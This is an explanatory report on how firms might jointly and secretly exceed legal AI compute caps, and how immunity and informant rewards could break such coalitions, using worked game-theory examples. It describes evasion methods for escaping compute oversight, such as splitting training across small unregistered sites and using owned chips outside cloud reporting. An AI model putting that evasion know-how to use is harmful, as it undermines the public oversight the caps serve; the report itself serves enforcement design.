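# Collusion and defection incentives among firms evading AI compute limits

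## What would a secret joint training run be, and which limits would it break?

A compute limit is a legal cap on the number of computing operations that a developer may use to train one AI model. Proposals for such caps often include compulsory registration of large groups of AI chips, so that inspectors know where the chips are. If a cap became law, a few developers could secretly agree to exceed it together. Their agreement would have the same weakness as a price-fixing cartel, because each member profits while all stay silent, but each also holds evidence that could incriminate the others. Competition authorities exploit that weakness by sparing the first cartel member that confesses from punishment, and some agencies also pay informants.

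It is an open question whether similar offers would break up a group of AI developers, and how much that depends on the group's size. No published model seems to cover exactly this game, but economists have long studied cartels, immunity for members that confess and payments to informants, and AI policy researchers have worked for several years on how authorities could police a compute limit.

### Why regulators count operations

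Training uses a very large body of data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). A standard estimate is C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens under this formula.

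Regulators would rather limit what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), falls back on limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas computing operations are relatively easy to define and measure. Compute is also easier to regulate because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million and concludes that only a handful of companies can afford the infrastructure. A regulator tracking compute would therefore have few firms to monitor.

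Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. A fixed cap on operations would therefore allow stronger models every year, which is why their treaty also restricts research into better algorithms.

### Thresholds that trigger duties, and caps

Under most compute thresholds in law, a developer that crosses the threshold may keep training but takes on obligations. The table compares the cap in the draft treaty with three such rules, as described in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

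| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What follows above it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for training mainly on biological sequence data) | Developer reports the run and its security and risk practices | In effect October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing | Enacted 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; penalties up to $1 million | Enacted 2025 |
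| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for further training of existing models) | Prohibition | Proposal |

A firm that hides a training run from SB 53 avoids some disclosure and a penalty of at most $1 million, and few firms would set up a secret operation for that. Under a compute cap, a hidden run produces a model that law-abiding competitors may not train. Only that gain is large enough to tempt firms to collude, and then to betray each other.

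Below the prohibited level, Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also require registration of every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). They chose 16 partly because such a cluster needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Chips that work together over a network count as one cluster even if they are in different buildings, so a secret run across several small sites would break the registration rule as well as the cap. The draft also points towards heavy sanctions, because it presumes that any unauthorised run beyond the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

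A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be far below current practice, so many developers would already know how to train a model that exceeds it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap.

No cap of this kind bound developers in the United States at the start of December 2026. The closest is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an opinion column hostile to the bill, says it would halt work on every system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department has staff and safety rules. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) gives the same compute figure.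 Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which Heffernan says means loss of the federal charter and forfeiture of intellectual property and assets. By early November neither chamber had held a hearing or a vote on the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes members of Congress still drafting and reworking other AI bills. The EU threshold only triggers duties, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

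By June 2026, Anthropic had written that it would expect to slow or pause frontier development if its rivals verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down until safety research catches up. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) suggest in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* that the essay may have opened a new phase in the debate.

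### What it would cost to stay out of sight

According to the paper proposing the treaty, intelligence services can probably locate data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and likely to be quite difficult below 100. Evaders therefore have a reason to keep each site small.

In finance, "structuring" means splitting a large transaction into small ones that escape the reporting rules against money laundering. Seferis and Fist apply the term to AI, where compute structuring means splitting or altering a training workload to avoid regulation. They judge that authorities could probably detect it, but their method depends on cloud providers. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers record what their machines do and check who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to one another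 or to a central body. Such reporting exists only in part so far. The method also covers only rented computing, so if a group of firms owned its chips and kept them on its own premises, cloud providers would have nothing to record.

Rahman estimated how much hardware that route would require. In the threat model, a well-resourced developer keeps each site within the 16-H100 limit and links the sites by ordinary consumer internet, while an authority actively looks for it. Rahman's simulator starts from the chips' raw computing power and applies two discounts. The first is for efficiency, because each operation contributes less to training when distant sites exchange updates over slow connections. The second is for quality, because small sites lack the memory for a large model, and a conventional data centre could match the resulting undersized model with fewer operations.

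On these assumptions, the hardware costs about $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶, excluding premises and staff. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the dispersed run costs about three times as much as the same run in one place, so roughly two thirds of its cost comes from dispersing it to keep it hidden.

After the quality discount, Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would yield a model that an efficient data centre could match with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is close to the estimated training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, though newer algorithms would make the evaders' model considerably more capable. The $31 million run corresponds to about 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The larger run therefore costs more than 120 times as much but provides only a little over three times the useful compute. Rahman looked for the cheapest way to reach each operation count,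 though, so an evader who cared about quality might do better.

To set the run's length, Rahman borrows a bound on useful training time, T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. A run longer than T would achieve less than one that started later with better technology. At present growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow all three kinds of growth and extend T to 740 days, and uses that figure in the cost estimates. Evaders might choose a shorter run because a long one gives the authority more time to find it, but Rahman reports that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds by a wide margin.

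The estimates are best read as orders of magnitude. The efficiency discounts rest on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel. Rahman extrapolates by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below even the treaty's cap. Rahman considers the broad finding robust but the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain. Some assumptions favour the evader, such as an unlimited supply of fresh, high-quality training data. Rahman also works at MIRI, which argues for a halt and drafted the treaty, and the paper recommends a tighter version of it. None of this makes the estimates wrong, and the one for 10²⁴ FLOP is the most solid because it requires the least extrapolation.

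The treaty has changed in response. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an amendment that counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed, which it says nearly doubles an evader's cost. Rahman's later paper puts the increase at about 50 per cent at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would raise the cost from $31 million to around $46 million. A large company could still afford the run under either estimate.

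MIRI's post also points out that although the original text already outlawed dispersed training, an inspector who came across one small site would find a group of chips that looked lawful. The site's owner could deny any connection to the others. An informant who knows how the sites are connected can supply the missing evidence, which is a large part of what an authority would be paying for.

### Why join forces, and why not

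Rahman considers a single developer evading the limits. A well-funded company could cover $1.6 million or even $46 million without a partner's money. It might want partners at $3.8 billion, since five firms sharing equally would pay $760 million each, but the poor return on going from $46 million to $3.8 billion makes that an odd reason to form a conspiracy.

Scarce chips are a better reason for firms to train together. If a registry tracks most of the world's AI chips, no single firm may hold enough untracked ones, especially since dispersed training needs more chips than ordinary training, but several firms could pool theirs. Expertise could also be scarce. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and a firm may lack the particular specialists it needs.

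Fear of a rival is another motive for a joint run. Felstead describes how this fear works against voluntary pauses, since each laboratory may believe it is more careful than the others and so conclude that it should keep going. When an open letter in 2023 asked all of them to stop for six months, none did, because none could be confident that the others would follow. A legal cap would not remove that suspicion. A firm that suspects a competitor of training in secret can report it, start its own secret run, or ask to join the competitor's, which at least guarantees that the competitor does not finish first.

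However, a firm that evades the limits alone keeps the whole gain, gives away no trade secrets, and has no partner that could report it. Dividing the purchases among several buyers would make each less conspicuous to financial investigators, but more people would know what the chips are for. Firms would probably choose a joint run only when they could not get the hardware or the people alone, or when each feared the other's run more than it feared exposure.

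### The players and their choices

The three kinds of player that matter are the coalition, insiders and the authority. The coalition is the n firms that carry out the forbidden run. Insiders are employees, contractors or suppliers who know enough about the run to report it, and a dispersed run needs many more of them than one in a single data centre would. The authority looks for hidden runs, punishes them and decides what to offer informants; the draft treaty already provides for whistleblower incentives.

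The joint gain, V, is the total private value of the run to the coalition if nobody discovers it, so an equal share is V/n. The fine, F, is the money value of all sanctions on one firm if the authority discovers the run, including lost licences and confiscated assets. Outside detection, p, is the probability that the authority discovers the run without an informant. The authority may grant leniency, which is full or partial immunity from the fine, to a firm that reports, and it may also pay the first informant a reward, R.

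People use "defection" in opposite senses. In the debate over pauses, a laboratory defects when it resumes training while the others remain paused. In a coalition that is already breaking the law, a firm defects when it reports the run to the authority.

Suppose two firms, A and B, run a secret project together, and each must decide whether to stay silent or report it. The figures below are in millions of dollars and are invented only to explain the game theory terms. Each cell lists A's figure first, then B's.

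| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 100, 100 | −150, 60 |
| **A reports** | 60, −150 | −45, −45 |

If both firms stay silent, they split a joint gain of 200. If only one reports, the run ends, the informant collects a reward of 60 and escapes the fine, and the other firm pays 150. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each firm's expected payoff is −45, the average of 60 and −150. For simplicity, the table leaves out insiders and the chance that the authority finds the run unaided.

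Each number is a payoff, which is what a firm ends up with given both firms' choices. A firm's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. If A expects B to stay silent, A gets 100 by staying silent and 60 by reporting, so its best reply is to stay silent. If A expects B to report, A gets −150 by staying silent and −45 by reporting, so its best reply is to report. B faces the same comparisons.

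A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing its choice alone. This table has two. In the first, both firms stay silent. A coalition with this equilibrium is called stable, because no member gains by reporting if it expects the others to stay silent. In the second equilibrium, both firms report, even though this leaves each of them 145 worse off than if both had stayed silent. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

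If the reward rises from 60 to 140 and nothing else changes, a firm now does better by reporting even when its partner stays silent, getting 140 instead of 100. It still does better by reporting when its partner reports, getting −5 on average instead of −150. Mutual silence is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Both firms report and get −5 on average, though each would have got 100 if both had stayed silent.

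## When does informing pay a firm more than its share of the gains?

The two-firm example took each payoff as given and ignored the chance that the authority finds the run without an informant. A firm deciding whether to report would have to calculate its payoffs from the joint gain, the fine, the reward and that chance. The condition below is simple arithmetic, not a published result, and the dollar figures that illustrate it are invented.

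### The value of silence

Suppose n firms share the gain equally, and each decides once, without seeing the others' choices, whether to report. If all of them stay silent, the authority may still find the run. With probability 1 − p it does not, and each firm keeps V/n. With probability p it does, the gain disappears and each firm pays F. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives what a firm can expect from silence:

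(1 − p)V/n − pF

A lone informant with full immunity gives up its share and pays no fine, so its payoff is simply the reward, R. Mutual silence is therefore an equilibrium only if

(1 − p)V/n − pF ≥ R

The fine appears on the left because a silent firm risks paying it and an informant does not. As in the two-firm example, a firm has another reason to report if it fears that a partner will report first.

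Suppose three firms split a joint gain of $12 billion equally, with a 10 per cent chance that outsiders detect them and each is fined $1 billion. A firm that stays silent has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its $4 billion share, worth $3.6 billion on average, and a 10 per cent chance of paying the fine, which costs it $0.1 billion on average. Its expected gain from staying silent is therefore $3.5 billion.

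Suppose the authority pays the informant a fraction, a, of the fines it collects from the other two firms. Those fines total $2 billion, so the informant would receive $0.6 billion if a is 30 per cent and $2 billion if a is 100 per cent. Both amounts are well below $3.5 billion, so the coalition holds.

A higher fine would change this, because it makes silence riskier and also enlarges the reward. With n − 1 partners paying, the reward is a(n − 1)F. Setting that equal to the value of silence and solving for the fine gives the level at which a firm is indifferent:

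F = (1 − p)V / (n[a(n − 1) + p])

With three firms and the other figures unchanged, this is $3.6 billion divided by (2a + 0.1).

| Offer to the first informant | Reward at a fine of $1bn | Fine per firm above which the coalition breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity only | none | $36bn |
| Immunity and 30% of the partners' fines | $0.6bn | about $5.1bn |
| Immunity and 100% of the partners' fines | $2bn | about $1.7bn |

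Nobody knows the size of the joint gain V, so the ratio of gain to fine is more informative than either number. With three firms and a 10 per cent chance of detection, a reward equal to all of the partners' fines breaks the coalition if the joint gain is less than seven times the fine on one firm. A reward of 30 per cent of the partners' fines does so only if the gain is less than about 2.3 times the fine on one firm. In the example the gain is twelve times that fine, so neither reward would break the coalition.

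### Why immunity alone does so little

The $36 billion in the table is also the fine at which the firms would no longer join the run. An informant with immunity and no reward ends up with nothing, just as if it had never joined, so in this simple game immunity alone breaks up only coalitions that were not worth forming.

A reward can still matter if conditions change after the firms have joined. Suppose an inspector visits one of the sites and the firms raise their estimate of p, the chance of detection. With immunity alone, a firm in the example would report once its estimate rose above 80 per cent. A reward of $0.6 billion lowers that threshold to 68 per cent, and one of $2 billion lowers it to 40 per cent. Inspections and rewards can therefore partly substitute for each other.

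The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo's first paper on the subject, *Optimal Leniency Programs*, similarly distinguished "moderate" programmes, which only reduce or cancel the informant's penalty, from "courageous" ones, which pay informants. In that paper, moderate programmes had no effect on organised crime, while courageous ones could deter it completely.

In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo (2004) later softened the verdict on moderate programmes, finding that they too may deter cartels, partly because they protect a firm that cheats its partners from the fine it would otherwise risk. In a price-fixing cartel, a firm can secretly undercut the agreed price, profit from taking its partners' customers, and then report the cartel to escape punishment. Firms sharing a training run have no agreed price to undercut, and the nearest equivalent is leaving with knowledge or a copy of the model. Unless the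 informant can do that, immunity probably has less effect on a training coalition than on a cartel.

### Paying informants out of the fines

The main result of *Divide et Impera* is that a high enough finite fine deters every cartel if the authority gives the first informant all the fines paid by the other members. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, a survey that he says reflects his own strong views, stresses that this works without any inspections. By contrast, under the standard theory of punishment, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, even an infinite fine deters nobody if the chance of detection is zero.

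The same is true in the three-firm example. If p is zero, silence is worth the full $4 billion, and two partners' fines total more than that if each fine is above $2 billion. An authority with no inspectors could break the coalition, provided it could collect those fines and the informant brought adequate proof.

Rewards can do this because a secret agreement holds only if each member expects to profit from joining and also prefers loyalty to betrayal. Spagnolo argues that an authority can upset the second condition with far lower penalties than the first. In the example, joining becomes unprofitable at a fine of $36 billion. If the informant receives all of the partners' fines, loyalty becomes less profitable than betrayal at about $1.7 billion, which is less than 5 per cent of that amount. Similarly, according to Spagnolo's survey, Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2007), in *Optimal Fines in the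 Era of Whistleblowers*, found that rewards reduce the smallest fine with any deterrent effect on price-fixing to below 10 per cent of earlier estimates based on Becker's approach.

Spagnolo's theorem is consistent with the worked example because it applies only if fines are high enough, and in the example they are not. The informant there receives all of its partners' fines, but two fines of $1 billion are less than the $3.5 billion expected value of its share, so the coalition survives. If the fine were $2 billion per firm, silence would be worth $3.4 billion and the reward would be $4 billion, so each firm would report. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, state the same condition when they describe Spagnolo's result. In their own model, fines are too low for audits alone to deter a cartel, and positive rewards deter more than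 reduced fines do.

The authority might instead keep the fine at $1 billion and top up the reward from public funds. To break the coalition, it would have to offer more than $3.5 billion, say $3.6 billion. Three firms could then start a run just to report it. One would collect $3.6 billion and the other two would pay $2 billion in total, leaving the group a profit of $1.6 billion to divide. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a run just large enough to break the draft treaty's cap would cost about $1.6 million. Spagnolo prevents this by limiting the reward to the total of the other members' fines, so that a group cannot profit by taking turns to inform. In the example, the limit would be $2 billion, and only a higher fine could raise it.

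Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, set rewards aside because they considered paying firms that had colluded to be generally politically unfeasible. That objection would have some force here, since a reward large enough to break the coalition in the example would give several billion dollars to a company that had just helped break the law. Aubert and colleagues would also pay individual employees, who are more numerous than firms and may accept much less.

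### Offers that make collusion cheaper

Leniency lowers the penalty that a wrongdoer expects, which can make collusion more attractive. Motta and Polo studied a strategy in which firms fix prices until the authority opens an investigation, then confess, pay the reduced fine, compete for a while and return to price-fixing. Confessing is part of the firms' plan, so it does not betray the other members.

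The same thing could happen with a training run if the fine were larger. At $40 billion per firm, the expected fine is $4 billion and the expected gain only $3.6 billion, so no firm in the example would join. If the authority halves the fine for every firm that confesses once inspectors arrive, the expected fine falls to $2 billion and joining becomes worth $1.6 billion. The discount therefore creates a coalition that the full fine would have prevented. At a fine of $1 billion, the same discount would add only $0.05 billion to a payoff of $3.5 billion.

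This arithmetic assumes that the inspectors would have proved their case anyway. Motta and Polo allow for failed prosecutions, and in their model confessions make a conviction certain and free staff to investigate other industries. They find that these benefits outweigh the lost deterrence when an authority has limited resources. An authority that could deter collusion through fines and inspections alone should offer no leniency. Some of their other findings depend on narrower assumptions, including that a firm that breaks with the cartel can neither report its former partners nor be convicted itself. Spagnolo points out that this assumption rules out the spontaneous betrayal his own work relies on.

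Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, looked for the most effective offer when firms may plan their confessions. In their model, two identical firms can fix prices in every period, and only the first informant receives leniency. If the informant receives the whole of its partner's fine, what one firm pays the other collects. Two firms that report every period and are equally likely to be first therefore pay nothing on average, and they keep their cartel profits. Too small an offer leaves ordinary silent collusion intact, while too large an offer encourages this routine. The best compromise is

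q = (1 − p) / (1 − δ/2)

Here q is the share of the informant's fine that the authority cancels, and δ is the value a firm places today on a dollar of profit one period later. If q is 1, the informant pays nothing, and anything above 1 is a reward. If the chance of detection, p, is 10 per cent and δ is 0.9, q is about 1.64, so the informant would pay no fine and receive 64 per cent of its amount. Giving the informant its partner's entire fine would make q equal to 2. Chen and Rey conclude that Spagnolo's full reward is too generous, but under their formula the best offer still includes a reward whenever p is less than half of δ. The best offer also rises as p falls.

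Their objection applies only in part to AI. A cartel that confesses keeps the profits it has already made, whereas a training coalition might lose everything if the authority seized the model. The objection still holds if some of the gain survives the seizure. Suppose the three firms finish the run, extract $1 billion of value that the authority cannot recover, and then report by agreement. If the informant receives all of its partners' fines, the group pays nothing on net and keeps the $1 billion. If the informant receives 30 per cent, the group pays a net $1.4 billion, more than it gained. The smaller reward therefore deters planned confessions, but the fine must be $5.1 billion instead of $1.7 billion to get a firm to inform when the partners have not agreed to report. An authority could safely offer a larger reward if it could seize models reliably, or if it paid only for reports made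 before training was complete.

Sauvagnat (2010), in *Prosecution and Leniency Programs*, suggests a different safeguard, granting amnesty only if exactly one member reports. That would remove the benefit of a mass confession, but a group could respond by choosing one member to confess and sharing the proceeds.

Chen and Rey show that barring repeat offenders from leniency, one possible response to planned confessions, can defeat the whole programme. Two firms could confess once, after which neither would qualify for leniency again or gain anything by reporting the other. Under a compute limit, a coalition could in principle confess to a cheap run and then begin the one it wanted. Chen and Rey prefer to monitor exposed firms closely, which also lets the authority safely offer more generous terms.

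Immunity without a reward can help partners police one another. Suppose two of the three firms take the finished model and leave the third with nothing. If the cheated firm stays silent, it still faces a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion fine, an expected loss of $0.1 billion. Without immunity, reporting would cost it the full $1 billion, so its partners could ignore any threat to go to the authority. Immunity removes that cost and makes the threat believable. Spagnolo (2000), in *Self-Defeating Antitrust Laws*, found that such programmes may make collusion enforceable even between firms that meet only once, as the partners in a single training run might. A reward worth more than silence removes the problem, because the firm would then report whether or not its partners had cheated it. In the example, rewards of $0.6 billion and $2 billion are too small for that. They would make a cheated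 firm keener to report, but a firm that had received its share would still stay silent.

### What an informant keeps, and what it loses

An informant could gain more than the reward, because its partners would probably also be its competitors, and fines or lost licences would weaken them. In Ellis and Wilson's (2001) model, which Spagnolo's survey describes, firms may report a cartel solely because the penalties raise their rivals' costs. The effect could be stronger among AI developers. Under the "corporate death penalty" in Sanders and Casar's bill, an informant with immunity might eliminate two of its main competitors.

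The informant may also keep what it learned, since no authority can confiscate its engineers' knowledge of which methods worked. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts research into better algorithms, so the firm might not be able to use much of that knowledge lawfully under it. It probably could if the rules only capped computing operations.

In the condition, gains of this kind are added to the reward. If the informant in the example receives all of its partners' fines, staying silent is worth $1.5 billion more than informing, so the coalition would break if weaker rivals and retained knowledge were worth more than that to the informant. With a 30 per cent reward, they would have to be worth more than $2.9 billion. These sums are large but not implausible, since each firm stood to gain $4 billion from the run itself.

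A firm may join the coalition because it fears a rival, and the same fear can lead it to report, since a report stops the rival's training run as well as its own. This incentive disappears if the rival is outside the coalition, perhaps in a country that does not enforce the cap, because a report would then stop the firm's run but not the rival's.

Confession also exposes a firm to losses that immunity does not cover. In the United States, private parties can sue a price-fixing cartel for three times their losses, and Spagnolo notes that this prospect worried potential informants until a 2004 law reduced their liability. Law-abiding developers might bring similar claims against a firm that had trained in secret, although it would be hard to show what the run had cost them. Confessing can also hurt a firm's reputation. Spagnolo describes a model by Motchenkova and van der Laan (2005) in which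 large, diversified firms are less inclined to report, because a conviction in one market loses them customers in others. Many of the companies with enough chips for a secret run would fit that description. In the same model, however, such firms are also less likely to join a cartel at all.

Finally, an informing firm is paid the reward only if the others are convicted. Motta and Polo assume that one member's evidence is enough to convict all the others, because each has copies of the messages through which they coordinated. Partners in a training run would exchange data constantly and might hold similar records. But if a firm thought its evidence had only a 75 per cent chance of convicting the others, a reward of $2 billion would be worth $1.5 billion, and the fine needed to break the coalition would rise from about $1.7 billion to $2.25 billion.

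### Partners who value the run differently

Firms with equal shares may still expect different gains. One firm may believe the new model will transform its business while another doubts that it will work. Since a single report ends the run, the coalition's stability depends on the member with the most to gain from reporting.

Suppose two of the three firms expect a joint gain of $12 billion and the third expects $6 billion. The third firm values its share at $2 billion, so staying silent is worth $1.7 billion to it. If the authority offers an informer all of its partners' fines, which total $2 billion, the third firm reports. Any member that expects a joint gain below $7 billion would also report for that reward.

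To keep the doubter from reporting, the other firms could offer it a larger share, about 39 per cent of the project. The remaining 61 per cent would still leave them well above the point at which they would report. Spagnolo raises a related possibility, that cartel members might give a larger share to a leader who knows enough to incriminate everyone. But to make the right offer, the partners must know how little the doubter expects from the project, and the doubter has a reason to exaggerate its doubts.

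Firms' expectations would also change as training went on. Alexander and Cohen (2004), again as Spagnolo describes them, modelled a crime whose profit is initially uncertain. In their model, offenders who gain little confess and give up the gain, while those who gain a lot stay silent and risk punishment. Spagnolo warns against applying the result directly to cartels, because the model leaves out retaliation between partners and their repeated dealings. The result is harder to dismiss for a single training run, and it suggests that an authority relying on informants would tend to hear about disappointing runs and miss the most successful ones.

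### A prize too large to match

Some developers might expect a successful run to give them a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that no competitor could close. If three firms valued that advantage at $1 trillion, each share would be worth about $333 billion, and staying silent would be worth about $300 billion to each firm. Even if the authority gave an informant all of its partners' fines, it would have to fine each firm more than $143 billion to make informing pay more than silence.

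An authority cannot collect more than a firm is able to pay, which limits any reward drawn from fines. In the three-firm case, with a 10 per cent chance of detection, such a reward cannot break the coalition if the joint gain is more than seven times what each firm can pay. If each firm could pay $100 billion, the reward would be too small to break the coalition when the joint gain was above $700 billion.

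Cash fines encourage informing much more than other sanctions do. In the original example, when the informant receives all of the partners' fines, each extra dollar of cash fine per firm narrows the gap between the payoffs from silence and reporting by $2.10. The larger reward accounts for $2 of that, and the greater risk of staying silent accounts for 10 cents. An extra dollar of any other penalty, such as a lost licence, narrows the gap by only 10 cents. If the authority could collect only $1 billion in cash from each firm, total sanctions on each would have to exceed $16 billion before a firm reported.

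However, a firm has to weight the prize by the chance of winning it. A 1 per cent chance of $1.2 trillion is worth $12 billion to a firm that cares only about average returns, the same as the gain in the original example. Rahman's estimates of what dispersed hardware can achieve suggest that a secret run would struggle to match the best openly trained models, although better algorithms could change that. An authority may therefore be able to afford a reward that competes with a large prize, if the chance of winning the prize is small.

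Some firms care about more than money. A firm that believes the training run will determine who controls the most powerful technology in history may refuse any reward for informing, and may expect that a successful coalition would never have to pay the fine. Another might conclude halfway through the run that the model is dangerous, and want to stop it even without a reward.

A decisive advantage may also be hard to share. If one partner could take sole control of the finished model, the others' claims to a third of its value would be worth little, since no court would enforce a secret and illegal contract. But with a $1 trillion prize and a $2 billion reward, reporting would pay better only for a firm that was almost certain of betrayal, putting its chance of receiving its third below about 0.7 per cent.

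## How does stability change with the number of firms?

In the worked example, three firms that share a joint gain of $12 billion stay silent even if the authority offers an informant all the fines collected from the informant's partners. If a fourth firm joins and the joint gain stays the same, that offer breaks the coalition. The figures for training coalitions below are again calculated from invented values, with a fine of $1 billion per firm and a 10 per cent chance of outside detection.

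### Smaller shares and larger rewards

A new member weakens the coalition by reducing the other firms' shares of the gain and adding another fine to the total from which the authority pays the informant. When three firms become four, the value of staying silent falls from $3.5 billion to $2.6 billion, while a reward equal to all the partners' fines rises from $2 billion to $3 billion.

Solving the basic condition for V gives the smallest joint gain at which n firms stay silent:

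V = nF[a(n − 1) + p] / (1 − p)

The number of firms, n, appears both outside and inside the brackets, so the required gain grows roughly with the square of n when the reward is generous. If an informant receives all of its partners' fines, two firms need a joint gain of about $2.4 billion, three need $7 billion, four need $13.8 billion and six need $34 billion.

With the joint gain held at $12 billion, the payoffs are as follows.

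| Firms | Value of silence to each | Reward at 30% of partners' fines | Reward at 100% of partners' fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.3bn | $0.3bn | $1bn |
| 3 | $3.5bn | $0.6bn | $2bn |
| 4 | $2.6bn | $0.9bn | $3bn |
| 5 | $2.1bn | $1.2bn | $4bn |
| 6 | $1.7bn | $1.5bn | $5bn |
| 7 | $1.4bn | $1.8bn | $6bn |

The coalition is stable with up to three firms if the informant receives all of its partners' fines, and with up to six if the informant receives 30 per cent of them. If the informant received immunity but no reward, the coalition would not break until it had more than 100 members.

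With a 30 per cent reward on offer, six firms would break up if their estimate of the chance of outside detection rose from 10 to just 17 per cent, whereas four firms would hold until it passed 52 per cent. A larger group is also more likely to include a firm that doubts the project and values its share less than the others do.

Each firm's shrinking share would limit the coalition's size even if the reward did not grow. If the authority paid a flat $2 billion regardless of size, a coalition of up to five firms would stay silent.

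### Gains that every firm can copy

Assuming a fixed joint gain makes sense when the partners must divide a prize, such as a single lucrative contract. But a trained model is a file, so each partner can keep a copy. If one partner's use of the model takes nothing away from another's, a new member doesn't reduce anyone's gain.

If each firm gains $4 billion however many others have the model, staying silent is worth $3.5 billion to each firm in a group of any size, and only the reward for informing changes. If the informant receives all of its partners' fines, the coalition breaks once it has five firms, when the reward reaches $4 billion. If the informant receives only 30 per cent of those fines, the coalition doesn't break until it has thirteen firms, when the reward reaches $3.6 billion.

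These figures would fit partners that were in different lines of business or wanted the model mainly for their own research. Firms selling the same service to the same customers would compete its price down. In the Cournot model, a standard model of competition, each firm chooses how much to sell and the price adjusts. When all n firms have the same costs, each firm's profit is proportional to 1/(n + 1)². If three such firms would earn $4 billion each, four would earn about $2.6 billion each and six about $1.3 billion, a faster decline than in the equal split of $12 billion. The coalition would still break at four firms if the informant received all the fines, but at six instead of seven if it received 30 per cent.

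The maximum size of a stable group therefore depends on what the firms want from the training run. A lead over competitors loses value as more partners share it, but reassurance that a particular rival will not develop the system first keeps its value. A group formed out of mutual fear could thus be larger than one formed for profit.

### Why silence needs trust

Even a stable coalition depends on firms trusting each other not to report. As in the two-firm example, a firm that expects a partner to report does better by reporting too, so universal reporting is also an equilibrium at every group size, even when the authority offers only immunity.

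The trust threshold is the lowest probability a firm must assign to each partner staying silent for its own silence to be worthwhile. This threshold depends on what happens when several firms report. Suppose the authority picks one informant at random, pays it a reward based on the fines of all the other members, and fines everyone else, including the other informants. *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders* (Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti, 2013) also assumes that one applicant, chosen at random, receives leniency.

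Take two firms, with a reward equal to the partner's whole fine, and let t be the probability that the partner stays silent. In billions of dollars, a silent firm gets 5.3 if its partner is silent and −1 if its partner reports. A firm that reports gets 1 if its partner is silent. If both report, each has an even chance of receiving 1 or paying 1, which averages zero. Silence pays if

5.3t − (1 − t) ≥ t

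This simplifies to 5.3t ≥ 1, so t must be at least 19 per cent.

With three firms, silence works only if both partners are silent, which has probability t² if they decide independently. Silence then brings 3.5, and otherwise it costs 1, so on average it is worth 4.5t² − 1. A firm that reports alone receives 2. If one partner also reports, the firm has an even chance of receiving 2 or paying 1, an average of 0.5. If all three report, the average is zero. The probability that exactly one partner reports is 2t(1 − t), so reporting is worth 2t² + 0.5 × 2t(1 − t), or t² + t. Silence pays if

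3.5t² − t − 1 ≥ 0

Solving for t gives about 70 per cent. With four firms, no amount of trust is enough to keep a firm silent, because reporting pays $3 billion and silence only $2.6 billion even if its partners are certain to stay silent.

The same method gives the thresholds for other group sizes and offers.

| Firms | Immunity only | 30% of partners' fines | 100% of partners' fines |
|---|---|---|---|
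| 2 | 9% | 12% | 19% |
| 3 | 33% | 44% | 70% |
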